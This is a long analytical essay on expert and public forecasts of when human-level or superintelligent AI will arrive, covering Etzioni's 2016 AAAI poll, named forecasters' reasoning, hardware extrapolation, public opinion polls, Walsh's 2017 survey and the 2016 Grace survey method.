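Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, put the question about superintelligence directly. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers whom it honours for significant contributions sustained over many years. It had one question, which gave Bostrom's older definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts gives the response rate as 41%, or 80 people:

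| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He was responding to headlines about killer AI, which he attributed largely to Bostrom's influence. He objected that the main data on human-level AI in Bostrom's book came from four surveys, including one of members of a Greek association and one of participants at a conference in Greece, and that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions. He thought Fellows of the AAAI would represent leading researchers more accurately. Forty-four of the Fellows chose to give their names, including the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist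 Rodney Brooks.

Etzioni added the last two rows of the table and concluded that, for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He admitted that surveys have limited scientific value and depend heavily on the wording and the choice of respondents. He also considered but rejected projecting forward from the current state of AI, because nobody had a quantitative measure of how close machines were to human-level intelligence.

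The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected first that Etzioni's headline was about a threat to humanity but his poll had not asked about one. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied to them gave at least a 15% chance that HLMI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity overall.

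Their other main objection was to the 25-year horizon. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, yet he was among the people most publicly worried about superintelligence. Bostrom, too, expected later dates than the experts in his surveys. Dafoe and Russell argued that a distant danger can still deserve work now, and gave climate change as an example. They added that the same reading of the poll could have produced the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

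In Etzioni's poll, the answer "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and the year 3000. Russell chose it, and so, presumably, did the Fellow who commented that superintelligence would take "Centuries most likely. But not never." The poll cannot distinguish their two views, though these have very different consequences for what to do about AI. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the results are also hard to compare with Müller and Bostrom's because Etzioni asked a different and simpler question, with only four possible answers.

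Dafoe and Russell nevertheless held that the two surveys were entirely consistent. The Future of Humanity Institute repeated this when it announced their article, but it was hardly neutral, since it was Bostrom's institute and Dafoe was a research associate there. The two-step calculation partly supports Dafoe and Russell. For the most-cited researchers, it gives about an 8% chance of superintelligence by 2041, twenty-five years after Etzioni's poll, and 7.5% of his respondents expected it by then.

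The closeness of those two numbers is something of a coincidence, however, because 8% is a probability and 7.5% is a share of people. If all 80 Fellows had thought there was an 8% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and that it would otherwise come later, they would all have answered "more than 25 years", and the share expecting it sooner would have been zero. Still, neither group of eminent researchers thought superintelligence likely within 25 years. The quarter who answered "never" are also broadly consistent with the earlier survey, in which the most-cited researchers left a 50% chance that the step from HLMI would take more than thirty years or never happen.

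Dafoe and Russell countered confident denials with a story from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to treat an expert's "never" as settled, but one famous mistake is weak evidence of how often such experts are wrong.

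Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and he maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which he said was his article's main point. He wrote only that "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements. He did not respond to the criticism that his poll had not included a question about risk, or defend treating 25 years as the limit of what can be foreseen.

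## What named researchers, executives and writers predicted, and how they reasoned

The polls collected dates from people who mostly gave no reasons for them. Several well-known people also made forecasts under their own names between 2014 and 2016, or had made earlier ones that were still in circulation. They were free to choose what to predict, and their targets differ as much as their dates:

| Who | When | What they predicted | Date |
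|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | November 2014 | A risk of "something seriously dangerous" from AI | Within 5 years, 10 at most |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2009 and 2012 | Human-level AI | 2028 on average |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and a director of engineering at Google | From 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Richard Sutton, University of Alberta | January 2015 | Human-level AI | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never |
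| Geoffrey Hinton, deep-learning pioneer at Google | 2015 | Human-level AI | 2070 at the earliest |
| Stephen Hawking, physicist | May 2015 | Computers more intelligent than people | Within 100 years |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | November 2014 | AI with intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people | Most likely centuries |

### The forecasts from earliest to latest

Musk gave the earliest date, though he did not say that human-level AI would exist by then. In a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists write for general readers, he wrote that general AI was progressing incredibly fast and that the risk of something seriously dangerous lay within five years, or ten at most. He said that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought that year, could know how fast, so readers had no way to check his evidence.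 *Musk on AGI Timeframes* reproduces the comment, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported it and its later deletion.

Legg, who worked at DeepMind, had published a date for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives it as 2028 "in expectation", meaning the average of a spread of possible years. The single most likely year was 2025. He based the forecast on what neuroscience and AI had achieved and what remained to be done.

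Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was only a year later. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him as saying that he had consistently predicted 2029 for a machine that passes a valid Turing test, which he equated with human-level intelligence. People often confused this date with the one he gave for the "singularity", 2045, by which time he expected people to have multiplied their own intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. The 2045 forecast is closer to superintelligence than the 2029 one, but it concerns people as well as computers.

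Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results), gave probabilities instead of a single year. In the slides for his talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, he called them an educated guess. He answered "Yes" to the question of whether human-level AI is possible, and put the chance that it would eventually happen at about 90%. He gave the other 10% to "never", and the only obstacle he named was that humanity might destroy itself first. The abstract of his talk a year later in UBC Computer Science's *The Future of AI* (2016) addresses superintelligence directly, describing artificial superintelligences as "not imminent" but quite possible "within our lifetimes".

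Bill Gates never named a year for superintelligence, but he made some shorter-term forecasts in the same online question session in which he said he was concerned about it. According to Design News (2015), he expected computers to be very good at vision, speech understanding and translation within ten years. He thought robots would also have mastered jobs such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient by then, and that people would use them very widely once they had. In remarks quoted by Crowe (2015) in *Bill Gates*, he said AI would become a concern a "few decades" after machines started doing many jobs. If that starts around 2025, AI would become a concern around the middle of the century, though Gates did not make this calculation himself.

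A reporter from The New Yorker overheard Hinton tell Bostrom at the Royal Society in London that AI would be achieved "no sooner than 2070." This is a lower limit, so the year by which Hinton gave AI a 50% chance must have been later. Sutton, by contrast, gave human-level AI a one-in-four chance by 2030.

Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes Hawking as telling a London conference that computers "will" overtake humans within 100 years, while Tech Monitor quotes him as saying they "are likely to". He argued that evolution leaves no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a person's, so computers can in principle match human intelligence. He then cited Moore's law, describing it as a doubling of computer speed and memory every two years, and said that genetic engineering could not improve people as fast. His argument does not explain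 why he chose 100 years. Fifty doublings in that time would make computers about a million billion times more powerful, so he was allowing a very wide margin.

Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave the latest date. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. His target was more demanding than most, because a machine could do most human jobs, and so count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), without wanting anything. The writer Martin Ford later asked 23 prominent people in AI for the year by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be at least 50% likely. Eighteen answered, and The Verge (2018) reported that their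 answers ranged from Kurzweil's 2029 to Brooks's 2200.

The dates these people gave are a poor guide to how worried they were. Kurzweil expected human-level AI within fifteen years, but his December 2014 article for TIME was titled *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre helped organise a conference on AI safety the next month, yet in *The Odds On AI* (2015) he gave general-purpose AI an "unusually low probability" in the near future. He noted that the only known example of technological intelligence took millions of generations of evolution in a very rich environment.

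### The Puerto Rico conference and the New York symposium

The conference that Aguirre helped to organise took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought together AI researchers from universities and companies with specialists in economics, law and ethics. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers excluded journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people could speak candidly. Much of what participants said about dates is therefore not on record, although several speakers released their slides.

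Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University spoke in a session called "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" Sutton had given a talk with the same title the day before. Musk, Bostrom and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a later session about whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. The New Yorker mentions a survey at the conference on how long it would take for an AI to reason indistinguishably from a person, but does not give the result.

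Selman's slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, describe a shift in opinion among AI researchers. When he co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, the general view was that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. Five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of research. Existing methods for planning and reasoning needed a description of the surroundings, which most robots had no way to get. With working perception, researchers could put those methods to use. Selman expected the combination to transform AI systems and said that more researchers now saw human-level AI as approaching, but he gave no year.

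In January 2016, Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI research, and colleagues at New York University organised a symposium there. Tegmark (2016) reports in *The Future of AI* widespread optimism about the pace of progress but much less agreement about whether or when human-level AI would come. Hassabis defined general AI as a system, or set of systems, that can do everything humans can do, and do it better, and he hoped for major progress within decades. Tom Dietterich spoke at length about the remaining obstacles. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft cautioned that human-level AI might be quite far off because so little was known about the human mind.

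Selman told the symposium that a good number of AI researchers could foresee systems covering "90% of human intelligence within a few decades". Such a system might not be close to human level, since the last 10% might be the hardest part. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College warned against thinking that human-level AI was a couple of years away, but also against thinking that it was too distant to need much thought. Max Tegmark, who wrote the account, thought Shanahan had captured the consensus. As president of the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark had an interest in that conclusion, but he recorded much the same range of views as appears in the individual forecasts.

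### Extrapolating from computer hardware

Many of the people who gave a definite date reasoned from the growth in computing power. AI Impacts lists Kurzweil, Sutton, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter among them. Moravec expected machines to rival human intelligence well before 2050, and Hutter thought it would happen not much later than the 2030s.

The method begins with an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. Call this B operations per second, and let C be the number of operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys today. If the computing power that this sum buys doubles every d years, it matches the brain after:

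years = d × log₂(B ÷ C)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to close the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the brain does 10¹⁶ operations per second and that $1,000 bought 10¹³ in 2015. The gap is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. Sutton's slides gave the doubling time for computing power per $1,000 as 18 months, so ten doublings would take fifteen years, and a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2030.

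The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions:

| Brain's operations per second | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2020 | 2022 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2030 | 2035 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2040 | 2048 |
| 10²⁰ | 2050 | 2062 |

The choice of budget also matters, because someone willing to spend $1 million instead of $1,000 could have bought in 2015 the computing power used in the example.

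AI Impacts compared the cost of hardware with a wage rather than choosing an arbitrary budget. According to Muehlhauser's summary of its 2015 analysis, AI Impacts took estimates of the brain's computation from a workshop on brain emulation and estimated when an AI running on such hardware could compete with a person earning $100 an hour. Depending on the assumptions, this would take 12, 28 or 40 years, giving dates from 2027 to 2055. Other estimates in the analysis gave about 2019 and 2042–2087, while a method associated with Moravec implied that enough computing power for a human brain was already available for about $3 an hour.

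Luke Muehlhauser had left MIRI by then and was studying AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that grew out of GiveWell. GiveWell published his study in October 2015, and he revised it in 2016. He put very little weight on hardware extrapolation because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude and the brain does not work much like a present-day computer. Good algorithms can also make up for weak hardware, and plentiful hardware for crude algorithms, so it is unclear whether matching the brain's raw speed is necessary or sufficient.

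He thought the method's most important weakness was perhaps its reliance on a very narrow measure of computing power, operations per second. Better algorithms or reprogrammable chips could matter a great deal without raising that number much, and he saw no clear way to extrapolate such advances. He also reported that most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software, not hardware, to be the main bottleneck. Computers had probably matched the power of a honeybee's brain for some time, he pointed out, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could look after itself outdoors as a bee does. Forecasters who allowed extra time for software had no trend to calculate it from, and every such allowance he had seen was a guess. Much of Sutton's 50% year rests on an allowance of this kind, as AI Impacts reports that he gave even odds that the software would follow within a decade of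 sufficient hardware.

Dates extrapolated from hardware trends agreed fairly well with expert opinion, but Muehlhauser warned against counting this as independent confirmation. Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations had been well known for years and may have influenced what the experts said.

Sutton answered the software objection with the history of AI. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, language and vision first thought human ideas were the key, then found that large-scale search or learning from large amounts of data worked better. Selman made a similar point about deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data before they succeeded. Many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime, which on this view shows that people can mistake a lack of hardware for a lack of ideas.

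Brooks gave a counterexample from flight. People had built winged aircraft for over a century, but researchers had only recently got one to land on a branch, as birds do. He wrote that faster computers helped, but that the advance came from working out the mathematics of how a wing stalls. Sutton's slides also cited real cases, which were tasks with plenty of data or a clear measure of success. It was an open question in 2015 how much of human intelligence resembled those tasks.

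Sutton also extrapolated the performance of the best Go programs, which had improved steadily since about 2005. He charted their strength in his slides and projected that a computer would be world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Extrapolating performance doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computation, but it can still mislead when researchers find a better method.

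### Listing the missing abilities

Other forecasters listed the abilities that human-level AI would need, noted which were missing, and estimated how long it would take to develop them. Muehlhauser described this as a way to find the earliest plausible date. For example, someone might argue that human-level AI needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a combination of logic with statistical learning, and that it must be at least twenty years away because none of these is close. Muehlhauser used such reasoning himself when he predicted confidently that human-level AI would not exist within ten years, but he added that he had never seen anyone base the number of years on much more than gut feeling.

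Brooks's list was the most detailed. He wrote that a deep-learning system could label a picture of a cat but had no idea what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. It had no goals, could not explain how it knew something, and could not work out what would follow if its knowledge were false. A Roomba avoids people as it avoids furniture, without knowing that people exist. He also pointed to Cyc, a project that had spent twenty years encoding common-sense knowledge in millions of logical sentences without giving any AI system even a simple understanding of the world.

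More optimistic people listed many of the same gaps. Hassabis said in 2015 that DeepMind's game-playing system failed hopelessly at tasks that needed long-range planning, knowledge of the world or waiting for a reward. Selman listed common sense among the important unknowns and gave an example from Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person sees at once that "it" means the table, but a program needs to know something about materials to work that out. The two sides disagreed mostly about how long such gaps would take to close.

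Tom Mitchell told The New Yorker that human-level AI is very far away if the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks that evolved for particular purposes. But if intelligence comes from a couple of dozen general mechanisms working together, he said, researchers might already have many of them. Not knowing which was true made the timing hard to judge. Twenty-five years earlier, Mitchell had felt that there were gaping holes, but he no longer did.

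Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked AI experts he met how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. The answers collected by AI Impacts include 5% from Melanie Mitchell for reasoning by analogy, 10% from Shanahan for representing knowledge, and 20% from Claire Cardie for language. At a constant pace, the rest would take 380, 180 and 80 years respectively. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away.

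The weak point is the assumption of a constant pace. Mitchell and Shanahan saw almost no acceleration, but Aaron Dollar, who put progress in robotic grasping at less than 1%, said that progress was speeding up. It is also unclear what 10% of the way to human level means, or whether two experts would measure it the same way. The survey's advantage is that people reported on progress they had seen in their own specialities, which they could probably judge better than the date of a distant invention.

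A missing ability can also arrive much sooner than an expert expects. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of an image was among the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine and would take at least another twenty years of basic research. A month later, Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system was only associating objects with words, without understanding what it saw. He conceded that human intelligence might work the same way, in which case he was wrong. Forecasters who list missing abilities therefore need to define in advance what would count as having them.

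### Declining to name a date

Some people thought no date could be justified. In October 2015 Hawking answered questions on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted the replies in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking said AI researchers had no consensus about timing and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that human-level AI would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime. This fits his forecast from May, since a limit of 100 years leaves both possibilities open for most of his readers.

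The best argument for this position is that progress may depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Stuart Russell told The New Yorker that AI would need more breakthroughs and that these can happen overnight. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) reached a similar conclusion from the history of deep learning, which took thirty years to develop from backpropagation, the method for training neural networks. During that time, many researchers were sure backpropagation had no future. The contributor wrote that nobody knew how hard the next steps would be or whether the whole approach would reach a dead end. Selman had cited the same thirty-year delay as evidence that hardware mattered.

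Brooks gave no date, calling the time scale "a completely open question", but in the same essay he wrote that AI with intentions of its own would most likely take centuries. He also told readers to relax, which is good advice only if an early arrival is very unlikely. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), MIRI praised his account of what AI could and could not do at the time, but complained that the wider debate had become about people's associations with the word "AI" instead of Bostrom's claims.

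In a 2013 analysis listed by AI Impacts, Fallenstein and Mennen forecast when there would be a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. They assumed almost nothing about AI and used only the time since the field began, roughly sixty years. They modelled the wait with a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. In its simplest form, a project that has already run for sixty years has a 60 ÷ T chance of still being unfinished after T years in total. That chance falls to a half when T is 120, another sixty years on. Their median was also about sixty years away, in the early 2070s, but it varied with the exact curve. Human-level AI itself would come after the sign they were predicting.

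Muehlhauser preferred to give a wide interval. His 70% interval for the number of years until HLMI was "something like 10–120 years", and he called even that unstable and uncertain. Counted from 2016, it runs from 2026 to 2136. He was confident that HLMI would not come within ten years, so most of the remaining 30% probably lay beyond 120 years or at "never".

He defined the target more precisely than most forecasters. He suggested that a machine would count as HLMI if it could do 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics at least as well as the median paid worker. The definition allowed the machine up to six months of training and a cost of up to 10,000 times the worker's. He expected by the time a machine reached human level at the last of these occupations, it would already be vastly better than people at many of the others.

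The dates that Legg, Kurzweil, Sutton and Hinton gave for human-level AI all fall inside Muehlhauser's interval, as does the end of Hawking's century, but Brooks's later date of 2200 does not. An interval this wide is little help to someone choosing between 2030 and 2100, but it does imply that arrival in the next few decades is a serious possibility. It gives no support to anyone who was sure that human-level AI would come by 2030 or that it would take centuries.

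## What the public expected

Pollsters mostly asked the public whether AI worried them and seldom asked when it would arrive. AI Impacts listed the surveys it knew of about the timing of human-level AI, and most of the participants were experts in AI or related fields. A few polls of the public asked about a fixed period, such as the respondent's lifetime or the next fifty years. No national poll from 2014 to 2016 appears to have let respondents name a year.

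### Polls about worry

Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015 and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In all, 44% said they were very worried (16%) or somewhat worried (28%). The word "eventually" allows for any date, so the poll doesn't measure when respondents expected such machines.

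Before they were asked about worry, 35% of respondents said they had heard nothing about recent developments in AI. Worry was more common among people with a high-school education or less (54%) than among college graduates (28%). When Monmouth University repeated the question in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out, the share who were at least somewhat worried had risen to 55%.

Rugg's *Survey Says* reports a Sky News survey in which almost half of Britons feared that robots could wipe out humanity. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) gives the headline results of a YouGov poll that the British Science Association released in March 2016. In that poll, 36% of respondents thought AI was a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Only the headline result on jobs had a time limit, with 60% expecting robots and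 AI to lead to fewer jobs within ten years.

In the United States, CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) asked 1,021 adults whether human or artificial intelligence was the greater threat to humanity, and 30% chose AI. It also asked whether computers would ever be able to tell right from wrong, and 43% thought they would some day, but it did not ask how soon.

### Lifetimes, fifty years and 2029

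In December 2014, soon after Stephen Hawking's warning to the BBC, YouGov asked Americans whether scientists would ever develop full artificial intelligence. YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014) reports these answers:

| Full AI will arrive | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Some day | 35% | 78% |
| In the respondent's lifetime | 21% | 68% |

Most people who expected full AI at all thought they would probably live to see it. Confident answers fell more when the question was limited to their lifetimes, with "very likely" dropping by two-fifths.

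These answers are hard to turn into dates because a lifetime ends at a different time for each respondent. Going by American life expectancy, a 25-year-old in 2014 could expect to live until about 2069, a 45-year-old until about 2050 and a 70-year-old until about 2030. A lifetime is also only an upper limit, so a 25-year-old who expected full AI in 2020 would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2065. And "somewhat likely" might mean a 60% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. The poll does show that most Americans did not think full AI was many generations away, but the typical date they had in mind could have been 2030 or 2060.

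*Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith, 2016) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 2,001 American adults from June and July 2015. The survey asked whether robots and computers would do "much of the work currently done by humans" within fifty years, which set the same date, 2065, for respondents of every age. Of those surveyed, 15% said this would definitely happen and 50% said it probably would. People under 50 were slightly more sceptical than older people.

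This fell far short of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the workers in the sample do not seem to have had anything like HLMI in mind. Of these workers, 80% said their own jobs would definitely or probably exist in their current form in fifty years, though managers and executives were less confident than manual workers. If most workers had expected machines that could do most professions as well as a person, more would presumably have expected their own jobs to change.

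A year earlier, Pew had asked about a narrower achievement with the same fifty-year limit. In Pew Research Center's *US Views of Technology and the Future* (2014), 51% of Americans expected computers to make art that people could not tell from human work. YouGov (2016) asked 4,389 British adults whether computers would become as intelligent as humans within 100 years. The question opened with the news that a Google program had beaten the European champion at Go, which may have made respondents more likely to say yes. Even so, no more than 28% of them chose any one of the four answers.

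The British firm OnePoll came closest to asking people to name a year. It surveyed 1,000 adults around the 2015 launch of *Humans*, a Channel 4 drama about AI. OnePoll presented Ray Kurzweil as forecasting that computers would be more intelligent than people by 2029, a stronger claim than his actual forecast of human-level AI. Almost eight in ten respondents thought it would take longer, but they may have been thinking of 2035, 2100 or never.

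Some websites did poll people about when to expect superintelligent AI, but only people already interested in the subject. IEET (2011), a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, asked its readers when machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence. Just over half (54%) said within three or four decades, about 11% said a hundred years or more, and about 10% said never. Almost 15% thought it had already happened, so some readers must have had a much easier test in mind than others.

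### Walsh's survey of readers and experts

The best comparison between experts and other people dates from early 2017. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, gave three groups the same questionnaire between 20 January and 5 February. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and asked for the same three probabilities. The median answers were:

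| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of The Conversation | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |

The AI experts had published at one of two selective conferences, in 2011 and 2015. The roboticists had published at a leading 2016 conference or were Fellows of a professional society. Walsh chose these groups because he suspected that the many artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers in Müller and Bostrom's sample had made its dates too early. He kept sending questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied, but he does not report how many experts he approached in either field. As with the earlier poll, there is no way to tell whether the respondents were typical.

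The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They reached the survey through a link in an article about Libratus, a program that had just beaten top poker players. The article also described a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who estimated that 47% of American employment was at risk of automation within two decades. Respondents had therefore just read about a victory for AI and a large threat to jobs, which may have led them to give earlier dates.

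These readers were not a representative sample of the public. About 85% had a degree, 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more, and over a third lived in Australia. Walsh did not test their knowledge of AI, but thought it reasonable to assume that most were not experts.

Walsh's medians look more exact than they are. Respondents could choose only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never", so nobody answered 2039 or 2061. He estimated each median from the two options between which the running total of answers passed 50%. For example, if 32% of readers chose 2030 or earlier and 52% chose 2040 or earlier, 50% is nine-tenths of the way from 32% to 52%, so the median is placed nine-tenths of the way from 2030 to 2040, at 2039.

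The median reader must have chosen 2040, and the median expert in each field 2075. If people treated the options as deadlines, the reader had in mind a date between 2030 and 2040, and the expert one between 2050 and 2075. The true gap could then be anything from 10 to 45 years, though Walsh's method gives 22 years for AI experts and 26 for roboticists. The experts' 90% years are even less exact because "after 2100" has no end date, but fewer than half the experts in each field were 90% sure of HLMI by 2100.

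Before giving dates, all three groups judged whether each of 70 occupations was likely to be automated within two decades. Readers chose 36.5 on average, AI experts 31.1 and roboticists 29.0. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* notes that the readers' average covers 473 people instead of 548, and that the paper does not explain why. People who expected HLMI sooner also tended to judge more occupations to be at risk, so the dates were at least consistent with respondents' other views.

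The readers and experts disagreed most about professional work. In the published version of *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 39% of readers but only 12% of experts thought economists were likely to be automated within two decades. The figures for electrical engineers were 33% and 6%, and for technical writers 54% and 31%. For lawyers, physicians and surgeons, the share was about 20 percentage points higher among readers than among experts.

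Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared, and that public expectations "may need to be dampened". He was partly worried about research funding, which had collapsed before in AI winters, when progress fell short of expectations. His advice assumes that the experts' dates were more accurate than the readers', which the survey could not establish. Experts' dates have since moved closer to the readers'.

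Experts had not always given later dates than these readers. The readers' 50% year of 2039 is almost the same as the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom reported for their whole sample. The most-cited authors in that sample gave 2050, about a decade earlier than the date Walsh's AI experts gave. Part of that difference may come from the method, because Walsh apparently counted answers of "never", which his charts put at the end of the scale, while Müller and Bostrom left them out.

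### The American survey of 2018

A survey of the general public found even earlier dates. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, had YouGov interview 2,387 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. YouGov selected 2,000 of them to match the population by gender, age, race and education (*Appendix A*). These respondents were much closer to a cross-section of the public than Walsh's readers.

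They were told that HLMI would exist when machines could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". They then gave the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports these answers:

| By | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 54% | 30–70% |
| 2038 | 70% | 50–88% |
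| 2068 | 88% | 70–97% |

The public's aggregate forecast, calculated with the method of Grace and colleagues, reached a 50% probability in 2026. The same method had given 2061 for the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were only a little more cautious than the rest, giving a median probability of 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068.

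Some of this 35-year gap may come from the definitions, because Grace and colleagues used a stricter one, which covers every task. The Center for the Governance of AI doubted that this explained much, because it thought the gap was too large and had found similar results in a small online trial in July 2017, when the median respondent gave a 44% chance by 2027. It says the trial used the definition from Grace and colleagues, but the wording it prints is about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much easier standard, so the trial does not settle the matter. Walsh's survey is better evidence that non-experts expected HLMI sooner, since all his groups answered the same question.

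The American respondents also may not have held these views firmly. Someone with no idea when HLMI will arrive may well answer "50%" for a date ten years away, meaning only that it might or might not happen. An expert who says 50% has probably compared that date with others.

Polls that asked for a simple yes or no found a much more cautious public. In 2018, half of Americans gave at least a 54% chance that machines would be better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks (HLMI) by 2028. In OnePoll's earlier British poll, only about two in ten respondents accepted 2029 as the date when computers would be more intelligent than people. Three-quarters of the Americans gave HLMI at least a 70% chance by 2068, but in 2015, 32% of Pew's respondents said that machines would probably or definitely not do even "much" of human work by 2065.

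Opinion may have shifted in those three years, and the British may be more sceptical than Americans. But how the pollsters asked probably matters too, because later yes-or-no questions also produced cautious answers. *Brookings survey finds 52 percent believe robots will perform most human activities* reported that just over half of 2,021 American internet users thought robots would be able to do most human activities within thirty years. Public First (2024) found that 47% of British adults thought AI could reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, slightly fewer than the year before.

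## Why experts' answers were decades apart

The forecasts of 2015 differed partly because people defined their targets and reasoned differently. But researchers in the same field who answered the same questionnaire also gave dates decades apart. The best evidence on why comes from the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in May and June 2016, because they randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question. Random assignment makes the groups much alike, so when their dates are very different, the likely cause is the question.

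### The 2016 survey

The 352 people who replied, 21% of those contacted, had all published at the machine-learning conferences NIPS or ICML in 2015. The invitation offered payment and did not reveal the subject. Most respondents worked at universities, and their median career length was six years. Each person received only some of the questions, to keep the questionnaire to about twelve minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a later repeat of the survey, counts 259 answers from these respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 97 about full automation of labour.

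In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the strict definition of HLMI came with instructions for respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

Each person's forecast began as three points. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The 40 was a typing error for 50.)

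To turn these points into a smooth curve, Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, which starts at zero in the present and climbs towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, determine how it climbs. When the shape is 2 and the scale is s years, the chance that HLMI exists t years from now is:

P(t) = 1 − (1 + t/s) × e^(−t/s)

A respondent who gave the median answers would put the probability at 10% at 15 years, 50% at 40 and 90% at 100. With s set to 24, the formula gives 13%, 50% and 92% at those times. These are close, but a curve with only two adjustable numbers, its shape and scale, usually cannot pass through all three points. A computer therefore searches for the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

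The average of everyone's curves, taken year by year, reached 10% after 9 years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

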